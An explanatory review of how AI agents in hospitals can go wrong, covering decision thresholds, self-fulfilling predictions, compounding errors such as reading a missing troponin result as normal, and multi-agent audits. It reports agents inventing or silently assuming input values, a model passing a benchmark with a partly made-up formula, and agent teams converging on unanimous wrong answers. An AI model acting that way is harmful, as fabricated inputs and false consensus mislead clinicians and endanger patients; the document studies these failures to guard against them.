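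A threshold chosen for alerts is usually too low for treatment orders. A low threshold makes sense when an alert leads to a nurse's visit, since an unnecessary visit takes only a few minutes. If software instead orders treatment at the same threshold, without a nurse's visit first, the hospital starts treating patients whose risk is too low to justify it. Raising the threshold would avoid this, but the model would miss more cases. A safer design might let the agent order blood tests but have a doctor decide whether to give antibiotics.

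The rule can lead to wrong decisions if its inputs are inaccurate. The 13% is an average, and patients just above the threshold probably have a lower risk. Poor calibration causes a similar problem. If treatment is worthwhile above a 10% risk and the model predicts double the true risk, the agent will treat patients whose true risk is just over 5%.

The benefit should also include only what the agent adds. If a doctor has already started antibiotics, an automatic order for the same drug adds no benefit. To check whether the model predicted sepsis before doctors suspected it, Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. But when Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions from before the first lactate test, it fell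 to 0.75. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis early may therefore come from tests and treatments that doctors order once they suspect it.

### Can a language model estimate the risk itself?

An agent could skip the risk model and estimate the risk from the patient's record. The evidence so far suggests that this is a bad idea. *REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 language models with six conventional methods, such as logistic regression, on seven outcomes, using two public sets of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The table gives the best AUROC among the language models and among the conventional methods for five of the outcomes in the older set.

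| Outcome | Best conventional model | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Sepsis | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Hospital stay over 14 days | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The language models came close to the conventional models only when predicting death. For readmission, even the best language model was barely better than chance. Across all the tasks, a language model beat the best conventional model only once, on a different measure, and by less than 0.01. Giving the language models worked examples helped in many cases, but not enough to change the result.

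The format of the data also affected the predictions. One large model, Qwen3-235b, scored up to 0.064 higher when the same patient data came as labelled fields instead of a row of comma-separated values. An agent often chooses the format itself, so its risk estimates could change for reasons unrelated to the patient.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because the conventional models learned from 6,600 patients in the same records, while the language models had no such training in the main test. But Wang and colleagues left the conventional models at their default settings, so better tuning could have widened the gap. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a hospital with a good local model would need evidence of that before replacing it.

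Hou, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction*, built a team of agents to predict death in hospital. One agent compared the patient with a similar patient who had died, and another compared the patient with one who had survived. A third agent, the integrator, used both comparisons to estimate the risk. The system flagged anyone with an estimate above 50%.

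A single large language model with no extra material had an AUROC of 0.763. The team scored 0.730 when the same large model played every role, and 0.706 when a small model served as integrator. The version with the small integrator ranked patients worst but caught many more of the deaths. Among 987 patients, of whom 190 died, the two teams gave these results:

| Integrator | Patients flagged | Deaths caught | False alarms |
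|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 76 | 28 | 48 |
| Small model | 374 | 116 | 258 |

Hou and colleagues trace the difference to the point at which each integrator classified a patient as high-risk. Both tended to give higher estimates to patients with more recorded illnesses, but the small model's estimates rose above 50% with fewer illnesses. If an agent had acted on every flag, switching to the small language model would have led to almost five times as many interventions, without anyone deciding to lower the 50% threshold.

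The small integrator did even worse at predicting readmission within 15 days. It flagged about 95% of the patients who returned, but also nearly everyone who did not (a specificity of around 4%). Readmission may depend on whether patients have support at home or take their medicines, and the records contained little information about such causes. An agent that booked a home visit for every flagged patient would book one for almost every patient.

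These results all come from old records at one hospital, and the system did not treat anyone. They still support a point in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, that a fair test compares an agentic system with the strongest simpler method for the same task. In Hou's main results, a language model fine-tuned on patient records correctly predicted 73% of the deaths and made far fewer errors overall than any of the agent teams.

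### A screening system that missed more patients in realistic data

Researchers at Mass General Brigham tested whether AI agents could find signs of memory loss or other cognitive concerns in doctors' notes. Their preprint, *An Agentic AI Workflow for Detecting Cognitive Concerns in Real-world Data* (2025), describes an early version of the system that gave separate subtasks to agents built on a small language model. The later study, by Tian and colleagues, used five agents to improve the system's instructions without human help and compared the result with a version whose instructions experts had refined by hand. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham develops autonomous AI*, the evaluation used more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients.

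The agents refined their instructions on a set of patients balanced between those with and without cognitive concerns. The researchers then tested the system on separate patients, with a more realistic share of cases. HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* reports that sensitivity fell from 91% to 62%, which means the system would miss 38 of every 100 patients with cognitive concerns instead of 9. The agents' version had a higher F1 score than the experts' version on the first set (0.93 compared with 0.87) but a lower one on the second (0.74 compared with 0.81).

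The lower share of cases can't explain this fall by itself, because it should reduce PPV but not sensitivity. More likely, the cases in the second set were harder to spot, or the agents had adapted their instructions too closely to the first set. Either problem could also affect other agents that refine their own instructions.

The human labels were also imperfect. When the system and the human reviewers disagreed, an independent expert sided with the system 58% of the time, so some of its apparent errors may have been correct. Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI agents detect early signs of cognitive decline* quotes a call for the field to "stop hiding these calibration challenges". The fall in sensitivity would matter more if the system decided who got a memory test. Staff can check the notes of a patient it wrongly flags, but they have little reason to reopen the notes of a patient it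 doesn't flag.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

A prediction can change what happens to the patient, which makes it harder to tell whether the model was right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to offer radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients predicted to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited most.

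Here is the example with invented numbers, for 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones:

| Policy | Slow tumours: alive after six months | Fast tumours: alive after six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives radiotherapy | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Only patients with slow tumours receive it | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

Twenty more people die, yet the AUROC rises because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

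A calibration check would show a problem at first, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast tumours would survive and only 20% did. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the model will learn to predict 20%. The predictions will then match the outcomes, and the refusal to treat these patients will look justified. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it cannot have improved treatment decisions. If using the model had changed anyone's outcome, its original predictions would no longer match what happened.

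*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs. A hospital might refuse ECMO to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, including some stem-cell transplant patients. Their survival may then get worse because they can't have the treatment. If ECMO later improves, the hospital won't find out that the treatment could now save such patients.

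An agent would make this problem worse if it withheld treatment from every patient below the threshold. Doctors don't always follow a model. Suppose they had treated 30 of the 100 patients with fast tumours anyway. About 12 of the 30 would have survived, compared with 14 of the other 70. The difference would suggest that the policy was doing harm, although the doctors may have picked the fitter patients. An agent that enforced the rule without exceptions would leave no treated patients to compare. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced, and learning from patients who received treatment despite a poor prediction. Both need some decisions that the agent did not control.

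An agent that only gives extra treatment to high-risk patients would not create this kind of prophecy if the treatment helps them. In the mathematical model of van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUROC then falls because fewer high-risk patients have the bad outcome. Their proof covers a simple case, with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real policies are more complicated, and the researchers recommend randomised trials to find out whether a model helps patients.

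A sepsis agent could also make its predictions look true without changing the patient's illness. The definition that Wong and colleagues used requires organ dysfunction, a culture, and at least two doses of antibiotics. An agent that orders cultures and antibiotics on every alert would supply two of the three parts itself. If 40 of Michigan's 163 false alarms involved patients whose organs were failing for another reason, such as heart failure, those patients would now count as sepsis cases, and the PPV would appear to rise from 13% to 35%. Wong and colleagues warn that alerts may already have had a milder effect of this kind by changing what doctors order, though the measured rate of sepsis did not change after version 2 arrived. Doctors limit the effect because they can decide that an alert is wrong and order nothing.

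### Successful alerts that spoil the training data

The second feedback effect occurs when a successful alert changes the data used to retrain the model. Hospitals retrain models because patients and treatments change over time. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining twice a year raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893 over six simulated years. But when an alert prevents an event, the record shows that the patient was flagged and stayed well, so the patient becomes an example of low risk in the training data.

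Suppose that a model flags 100 patients whose risk of kidney failure is 40%, and that treatment prevents three-quarters of the cases. The hospital acts on any risk above 15%. These figures are invented:

| Response to the alerts | Kidney failures among the 100 | Risk that a retrained model learns | Does it still flag them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 40 | 40% | Yes |
| Staff act on half | 25 | 25% | Yes |
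| An agent acts on all | 10 | 10% | No |

The agent prevents the most kidney failures but also damages the training data the most. After retraining, the model stops flagging these patients, the agent stops treating them, and kidney failures rise back to 40. The next retraining may restore the alerts, but by then 30 avoidable injuries will have occurred.

Treatment that prevents a predicted outcome can make a good model look bad, even before anyone retrains it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reports a simulation with a published model based on health records. In the simulation, clinicians treated some of the flagged patients who had actually gone untreated, and the treatment prevented some of the bad outcomes. As treatment became more common and more effective, the measured AUROC fell significantly, although the model had not changed. A hospital that saw such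 a drop could abandon a tool that was helping its patients.

This problem arises only if the agent's action changes outcomes, so an agent wouldn't cause it by ordering a test that nobody acted on or a treatment that didn't work. An agent could also make the problem easier to study, because it can log which prediction led to which order. When a doctor treats a flagged patient, it is often unclear whether the alert prompted the decision. Researchers could use the agent's log to train a model that predicts what would happen with and without treatment, an approach van Amsterdam and colleagues favour. They would still need data on similar patients who did not receive the treatment, and an agent that treats everyone above the threshold leaves very few of them.

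## How does an early error reach the final decision?

If an agent misreads a patient's notes, a risk calculator that works correctly can still give a dangerous answer, because it uses only the values from earlier steps. The remaining steps can also run correctly and carry the mistake into an order. In *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, Kantor (2026) argues that this compounding of errors across dependent steps matters more for agents than any single false statement. The article is a commentary and presents no data. Other researchers have measured parts of the problem, but only in simulated cases or existing records.

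### A patient with no troponin result

A hypothetical 52-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The doctor's note supports 2 points on the HEART score, one for his age and one for a moderately suspicious history. His electrocardiogram is normal and he has no risk factors. Troponin is missing from the note because the laboratory has not yet returned the result.

Troponin adds 0, 1 or 2 points, so his true score is 2, 3 or 4. A score of 0 to 3 means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate risk, so he could be in either category. But an agent that treats "not mentioned" as "normal" gives troponin 0 points, reports a score of 2, calls the risk low and drafts a discharge.

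The only error was in extracting the inputs. HEART is the right model for chest pain, the sum is correct, and a score of 2 does mean low risk. The later steps don't catch the error because each receives too little information.

| Step | What it receives | What it would need to catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Run the calculator | Five numbers, including a 0 for troponin | A separate value for "unknown" |
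| Interpret the result | A score of 2 | The range of possible scores, 2 to 4 |
| Draft the discharge | "Low risk" | The five inputs, each with the sentence or test result that supports it |
| Follow up | A discharged patient with no open tasks | A reminder that the troponin result is still to come |

Some newer systems pass on more of this information. In *LabFactory* (2026), the calculator returns the inputs it used and a derivation of the result, and the agent must extract inconsistent values again. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) checks that every input is present, that the units match and that the values agree with the original text. Only the comparison with the text would be likely to catch the missing troponin, because a troponin score of 0 is present and plausible but nothing in the note supports it.

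Even writing "not measured" in the record may not be enough. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) examines how language models interpret missing tests when they estimate a patient's risk of death. In one sample answer, given after an instruction meant to steer its reasoning, the model suggested that three missing measurements might reflect clinical stability and counted this as a protective factor. This inference can be reasonable, since doctors order fewer tests for patients who look well, but it would be wrong for the man with chest pain, whose result is just late.

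An agent that can explain the scoring rules may still fail to detect that missing facts leave the category undecided. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models can identify when incomplete facts are enough to determine a clinical score. The models failed at this even when they performed well with complete facts and could explain the rules correctly.

### How errors add up over several steps

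Suppose a system has k steps, each with the same chance p of an error, and the errors are independent. The chance that every step is correct is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 6, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. A six-step system whose steps are each 95% reliable would therefore make an error with roughly a quarter of its patients. With twenty steps, the figure rises to 64%. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about language models that grade medical answers, because errors can compound when several of these models work in sequence.

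The formula is useful as a warning but predicts poorly, partly because errors often share a cause. For example, the agent may misread the same ambiguous note at several steps. In the extreme case, all six steps fail together, so only 5% of patients are affected instead of 26%. But each of those patients has six errors, and no working step remains to catch them. The average is 0.3 errors per patient in both cases. For a given p, shared causes therefore reduce the number of patients with an error but make each error harder to catch.

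The chance of an error can also rise sharply after an earlier mistake. *ASCENT* (2026) tested o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, on 305 diagnostic cases that unfold in stages. When each stage began with the correct earlier conclusion, the model's overall F1 score was 0.72. When each stage began with the model's own earlier conclusion, the score was 0.10. At the fourth stage, the scores were 0.62 and 0.00. Newer models may recover better, and diagnosis in stages is harder than adding up points. But the result shows that a test that supplies the correct input at every step can greatly overestimate a system's performance.

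Later steps can also repair errors, which the formula does not account for. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) followed 630 diagnoses over three rounds as the models received more clinical data. By the third round, the models had corrected 111 of the 323 diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right at first, but 156 of the 307 that were correct at first had got worse. The number of correct diagnoses therefore fell from 307 to 262. Most of the 156 were still partly right, because the models usually identified the right kind of disease but missed the exact subtype.

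Many errors never change the decision. The next table shows what happens when an agent reads a missing troponin result as normal. *Unknown is not normal* by Vera Zúñiga (2026) assumes that troponin is worth 0 points in 75% of patients, 1 point in 15% and 2 points in 10%, and the probabilities in the table follow from those assumptions.

| Points from the other four inputs | Possible scores | Possible categories | Chance that "normal" gives too low a category |
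|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 to 3 | Low | 0% |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | Low or moderate | 10% |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | Low or moderate | 25% |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | Moderate | 0% |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | Moderate or high | 10% |
| 6 | 6 to 8 | Moderate or high | 25% |
| 7 or 8 | 7 to 10 | High | 0% |

The same mistake is harmless for a patient with 1 other point but puts a quarter of patients with 3 other points in too low a category. A more realistic estimate has to allow for errors that later steps repair and errors that don't change the category. In an invented example, errors affect 26% of patients, later steps repair a third of those errors, and one in five of the remaining errors changes the category. About 3.5% of patients then end up in the wrong category, which is more than one a day at a hospital that sees 40 patients with chest pain a day.

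### Code that keeps track of what is unknown

Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician and independent researcher in Chile, tested a way to prevent the troponin error. In her system, a language model only reads the note, and ordinary code makes the decision. The model labels each input as present, absent or unknown, and supports its claims with exact quotations. If a quotation doesn't appear in the note word for word, the code changes the label to "unknown". The code also converts units and rejects implausible values.

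The code then calculates the bounds, which are the lowest and highest scores still possible. For a score that adds up points, such as HEART:

lowest score = documented points + the fewest points each unknown input could add

highest score = documented points + the most points each unknown input could add

If all the possible scores fall in one category, the system gives an answer. Otherwise, it prompts the clinician for an unknown input that could change the category, then recalculates. For the man with 2 points, it requests the troponin result. Another patient might have 1 documented point and no electrocardiogram or troponin result. The possible scores run from 1 to 5, so the system might request troponin. If troponin is normal, the range shrinks to 1 to 3 and the category is low whatever the electrocardiogram shows. AgentMD also calculates a range when an input is missing, but this system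 uses the range to choose which input to request next.

The test used 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, 200 for each of six calculators. Besides HEART, these were CURB-65 for pneumonia, qSOFA for suspected sepsis, PERC and Wells for blood clots in the lungs, and Cockcroft-Gault for kidney function. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes from fact sheets. Each input had a 30% chance of being left out of the note, and Vera Zúñiga selected the cases so that half of the notes did not contain enough information to determine the category. Some notes also contained traps, such as a value from an earlier visit.

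A simulated clinician answered the systems' questions. The ideal version always answered correctly, although troponin was not yet available in 10% of cases. The "noisy" version could not answer 10% of questions, got 5% wrong and gave some numbers only as a range.

The table compares the bounds method with three alternatives. The first asks about every missing input, and the second uses the same code as the bounds method but treats missing inputs as normal. In the third, an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 reads the note, asks questions, runs the calculator and decides for itself. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the notes for the bounds method and the first two alternatives. Under-triage means placing a patient in a lower risk category than the true one.

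| Measure | Bounds method | Ask about everything | Agent | Missing = normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideal clinician** | | | | |
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Questions per case | 0.92 | 1.78 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Answered too early | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 40.0% |
| Under-triage | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| **Noisy clinician** | | | | |
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 88.0% |
| Answered too early | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 38.7% |
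| Under-triage | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 8.4% |

Treating missing inputs as normal under-triaged about one patient in twelve. In 40% of cases, this rule gave an answer before the facts had settled the category, but about four in five of those early answers did not under-triage the patient. The missing finding was often normal, or not abnormal enough to matter. In a further test with perfect reading of the notes, the rule's accuracy fell from 96% when a tenth of the inputs were missing to 82% when half were, while the bounds method stayed above 99%.

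With the noisy clinician, the system that treated missing inputs as normal had the highest overall accuracy, because Vera Zúñiga counted abstention (declining to answer) as an error. This system asked few questions, so it rarely had to abstain because the clinician couldn't answer. When it did answer, it was right 89% to 91% of the time, compared with about 97% for the bounds method and for asking about everything. A hospital that chose by overall accuracy would therefore pick the system that under-triages the most patients.

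The agent lost more accuracy than the bounds method when the clinician was noisy, but it under-triaged only 0.5% of patients, so nearly all of its errors were abstentions or overestimates of risk. It was better at reading notes with typos, abbreviations and copied text, scoring 99.8% compared with 98.6% for the bounds method. The main advantages of the bounds method are that people can audit its decisions and that a small model can do the reading. Vera Zúñiga does not claim that it is more accurate than a capable agent.

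One such model was Qwen3.5-9B, which ran on a laptop. It missed 17% of the negative findings in the notes but labelled them "unknown", so the system asked the clinician about them. About twice per 100 cases, Haiku instead recorded a finding as absent when the notes didn't mention it. This kind of error is more dangerous because the clinician may then send a patient home without a test.

Vera Zúñiga also tried the method on 584 published case reports of real patients. The documented facts were enough to determine the category in 52% of all reports and 13% of the HEART cases. Treating missing inputs as normal gave the right category for 69% overall and 22% for HEART. In 7% of the reports, the bounds method gave bounds that excluded the true answer because the language model had misread something. Once the model has labelled a finding as present or absent, nothing triggers the code to query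 it.

A single author designed this study, and the same physician reviewed the scoring rules and the assumptions about patients. The synthetic notes were cleaner than real ones. A Claude model wrote them, which may have given Haiku and the agent an advantage of about three percentage points in reading them. The accuracy figures are therefore probably too high, though Vera Zúñiga expects the differences in safety to be more reliable.

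### Right answers from wrong steps

MedCalc-Bench, the standard benchmark for medical calculations, treats an input that the note doesn't mention as absent or normal, so it can mark the troponin error as correct. It also checks only whether the final number is within 5% of the right one. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed 108 faulty cases and regraded the remaining 940 step by step. To pass, a model had to use the right formula, extract the right values, do the arithmetic correctly and give the right answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, although the change of cases and a stricter rounding rule also affected the comparison.

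One case shows what the original grading missed. A man has a blood sodium of 127 and a very high blood sugar of 527, which makes his sodium look lower than it really is. The correct adjustment is:

127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2

The model used a formula that it had partly made up:

127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4

The result was within 5% of the correct value, so it passed. The two formulas give the same answer at a blood sugar of 300, but at 1,000 the wrong one is almost 6 units too low. A hospital could test an agent on dozens of mild cases and not discover the error until a very sick patient arrived.

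Wang and colleagues also recorded which step failed first. Their method replaces the fixed 5% in the compounding formula with the measured chance that each step is correct when the earlier steps were correct:

P(all correct) = P(formula) × P(values, given the right formula) × P(arithmetic, given both) × P(answer, given all three)

This version doesn't require the errors to be independent. It also helps developers find the step that most needs work.

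The team then gave the models a library to retrieve the formula from and Python code to do the arithmetic. These are the error counts for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. One answer could contain several errors.

| Type of error | Without the aids | With both aids | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 170 | −78% |
| Wrong arithmetic | 426 | 74 | −83% |
| Required input missing | 308 | 131 | −57% |
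| Wrong value extracted from the note | 301 | 237 | −21% |
| Clinical finding misinterpreted | 305 | 223 | −27% |

The aids fixed most of the formula and arithmetic errors but far fewer of the reading errors. Asking the model to review its own work, without the aids, cut arithmetic errors from 426 to 101 but raised errors from missing inputs from 308 to 716. Self-review would therefore be a poor safeguard for the man without a troponin result. A language model counted these errors, and it agreed with experts on the extracted values 78% of the time in a sample of 46 answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern is more informative than the exact counts.

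*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) turns each calculator's rules into a program and tests it on eight examples before it is used on any patient. This reduces the risk of using a wrong formula, but a language model still has to read the inputs from the patient's note.

### Invented and misplaced inputs

Agents can also make errors in the tool call itself. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "tool hallucination" for a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or to a real tool with arguments it doesn't have. If an agent sends a "troponin trend" to a HEART calculator with no such field, software can compare the call with the calculator's specification and block it. Invented values are harder to catch. If the agent makes up a 0 for troponin, the call passes this check because the calculator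 has a troponin field and 0 is a valid entry.

Under *UniACE* (2026), a framework for grading agents, an agent fails if a required input is missing and it invents a value, silently assumes one or runs the tool anyway. It may ask for the value, explain what is missing or use a reasonable default. The last option is risky in medicine, because "normal" can look like a reasonable default for a missing troponin result.

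A value can also be real but come from the wrong time. *ClinLens* (2026) tested agents on patient data collected over many visits. In 1,010 attempts, the agents identified the right patient 89% of the time, but both the right patient and the right episode of care only 6% of the time. Some agents, for example, duplicated the links between chest X-rays and hospital admissions. In the wider set of 1,260 attempts, 111 gave the correct final answer through an invalid workflow. The grading was strict, and the tasks were closer to research than to bedside care.

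This kind of error could get past most of the checks described so far. If an agent finds last year's normal troponin result for the man with chest pain, it can supply an exact quotation, the right unit and a valid number. To catch the error, a check would also have to compare the date of the test with the time he arrived. Many calculator benchmarks don't test whether an agent can find the right result in a patient's records, because they give it a prepared note. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) comes closer to hospital practice, with 118 scenarios in which the agent must choose a calculator and find its inputs in a database of health records.

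### A case where noisy data did little harm

Some evidence suggests that extraction errors can be nearly harmless. In *Dementia-R1*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict dementia from doctors' notes at a South Korean hospital. The model first practised forecasting patients' scores on cognitive tests and rating scales. Another language model had extracted the correct answers from the notes. A clinician checked 600 of these extractions and found that 98.2% were correct. The 11 errors included made-up scores and confusion between two scales that share the abbreviation GDS.

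Kim and colleagues then corrupted the scores in 30%, 50% or 70% of 1,000 training samples and repeated the training. With 70% corrupted, the AUROC for predicting dementia fell only from 0.795 to 0.790. They conclude that extraction errors have a negligible practical effect on later steps.

The training method explains much of this result. For each sample, the model made eight forecasts. A correct forecast earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. Training then strengthened the forecasts that did better than the group:

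advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If a corrupted score is implausible given the patient's history, all eight forecasts will probably miss it. They then all earn 0, and because none beats the average, the model learns nothing from that sample. The share of samples with no effect on training rose from 71% without corruption to 84% at the highest level of corruption, so the model learned nothing from many of the false scores.

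But this experiment corrupted the training data, while the troponin error affects the patient information a system uses when making a decision. The team came closer to that situation when they hid test results from the trained model. Hiding the results of the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, lowered the model's AUROC from 0.835 to 0.794, and hiding all the cognitive scores lowered it to 0.781. A wrong score might do more damage than a hidden one, because the input would still look complete.

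The model still performed fairly well without the scores because the notes also described symptoms, medicines and what relatives had noticed. In a HEART calculator, by contrast, none of the other four inputs can reveal that the troponin value is wrong.

### Which errors spread and which die out?

An early error is unlikely to affect the final decision if software rejects it, if other information about the patient contradicts it, or if the patient is far from a decision threshold. Wrong arithmetic and calls to nonexistent tools are therefore among the easier errors to contain. An error is most likely to affect the decision when the patient is close to a threshold, the wrong value is plausible, and no later step checks it against the record. Such errors include treating a missing result as normal or an old result as current.

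The direction of the errors also matters. Random mistakes raise some patients' scores and lower others', so they may partly cancel out in a hospital's totals, though not for the individual patient. In a score like HEART, reading missing results as normal can only lower the score, so every patient it puts in the wrong category is under-triaged. These errors do not cancel out as more patients are scored.

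A later test result can also help correct an error. The man's troponin result may arrive an hour after the agent drafts his discharge. If the draft is still waiting for approval, the agent can recalculate the score and withdraw the draft. If the agent has already sent him home, someone has to notice the result and call him back.

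## Do several agents catch each other's errors or reinforce them?

A hospital could add a second agent to check whether the first has misread a troponin result. One agent might extract the inputs for the HEART score, another run the calculation and a third review both before a doctor sees the recommendation. Many such multi-agent systems imitate the tumour board, a meeting where surgeons, radiologists and cancer specialists discuss a patient together. Agents with separate roles should bring more knowledge to the case, and an agent may notice another's mistake more easily than its own. In experiments, some systems have corrected errors this way, while in others all the agents agreed on a wrong answer.

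### When two checkers share a blind spot

Suppose two agents check the same draft, each misses 10% of errors, and an objection from either one stops the draft. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of errors. The figure is higher if they tend to miss the same errors. Let p be the chance that each checker misses an error and r the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Then:

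P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p = 10% and r = 0.6, this gives 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%. The second checker then catches about a third of the errors the first one missed, instead of nine in ten.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

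The value of 0.6 for r is an assumption from Li and colleagues' review of language models that grade medical answers. They call it a plausible worst case for models from the same family, such as OpenAI's GPT models. They took it from a comparison of more than 350 language models, in which models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. But r measures how often two models fail on the same cases, and two models could give the same wrong answer whenever both fail yet rarely fail together. Li and colleagues say the value needs testing on clinical tasks, so the 6.4% illustrates the problem and is not a measured rate.

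Majority voting also helps less when the agents' errors are correlated. Li and colleagues consider three graders that are each wrong 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the majority is wrong 11.4% of the time, so running three models instead of one removes only about a quarter of the errors.

Models can share a blind spot because they learned from much of the same text. Li and colleagues call this the "shared ignorance problem". If that text says little about a rare disease, or about patients outside large Western hospitals, two models may agree on a wrong answer, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

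Checkers can also miss the same errors because of what they read. If the first agent wrongly writes "troponin normal" in its summary of the man with chest pain, a second agent that receives only the summary can't discover the error, even if a different company built its model.

### MedAgentAudit: how agents reach a false consensus

Agents can agree without independently checking the evidence, and clinicians may defer to this false consensus. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this danger among the main concerns in the 21 articles it reviews, though it gathers more arguments than measurements.

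Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined the discussions between agents as well as the final answers in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. The 2026 version of their study covers six multi-agent architectures. In two of them, agents with roles such as radiologist or surgeon analyse the case, and a coordinating agent merges their views. The original agents then review the result, with further rounds if they disagree. In another architecture, the agents vote without a coordinator, and confident answers carry more weight.

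Each architecture answered 100 questions from each of six public datasets with each of four language models, for a total of 14,400 cases. Three datasets consist of written questions, including some in the style of American medical licensing exams. The other three contain questions about scans or pathology images.

The team built a system called MedAgentAudit to identify what goes wrong in the discussions. They first collected 3,600 discussion logs. GPT-5.2 labelled the problems in 720 of them, and two clinical experts condensed the labels into ten types of failure. Two experts then read another 360 logs and found no further types. An automated auditor built on Gemini 3 Flash then checked for the ten failures at fixed points in all 14,400 cases, without influencing the discussions.

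| Stage | Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | An agent states a fact or visual finding that the case does not support | 16.63% |
| Reading the case | An agent answers without using the required input, such as the image | 4.59% |
| Discussion | The assigned roles do not suit the question | 22.71% |
| Discussion | An agent does not use the specialist knowledge its role calls for | 42.73% |
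| Discussion | Agents repeat their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence | 98.42% |
| Discussion | A conflict between agents remains unresolved | 9.33% |
| Decision | The system follows an agent's role instead of checking the evidence (authority bias) | 28.76% |
| Decision | The majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% |
| Decision | The system ignores contradictions in the reasoning behind an answer | 5.48% |
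| Decision | The system contradicts its own earlier conclusion | 18.53% |

Six clinical experts checked the auditor on 400 steps from the discussions, 200 that it had flagged and 200 that it had not. Three experts judged each step, and the majority decided. The auditor's average F1 score was 0.845. The experts rejected 48 of the flags but found only six failures among the unflagged steps, so the rates for common failures are probably somewhat too high. It is less clear whether the rates for rare failures are too high, because a few misses among many unflagged steps could offset the false alarms.

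The 98.42% figure includes every case in which any agent repeats its initial view even once, so it sounds worse than it is. An agent that was right the first time does no harm by repeating itself, but repetition is dangerous when a reader mistakes it for a second opinion.

By contrast, the 5.11% figure for suppressed minorities may understate the problem because it covers all audited cases, including those with no correct minority. In the second and third rounds, the system suppressed a correct minority at 17% to 19% of the steps where it merged views or made a decision. Authority bias also rose, from 35% at the first merging step to 69% at the third. Longer discussion may not fully explain these increases, because some architectures start another round only if the agents still disagree, which makes difficult cases more common in later rounds.

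### From a misread label to a unanimous wrong answer

One audited case was a multiple-choice question about a pathology image. The first agent chose the correct answer, A, but mistook a specimen label for a "surgical clamp" and described the scene as an operation. In the discussion that followed, the agents built on this description instead of correcting it, and they unanimously settled on B, which was wrong.

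A check of the first agent's answer would have found nothing to correct, because the error was in the description. Similarly, if an agent calculating a risk score invents a finding that doesn't change the patient's risk category, its result will be correct, but another agent may later use the invented finding to choose a drug.

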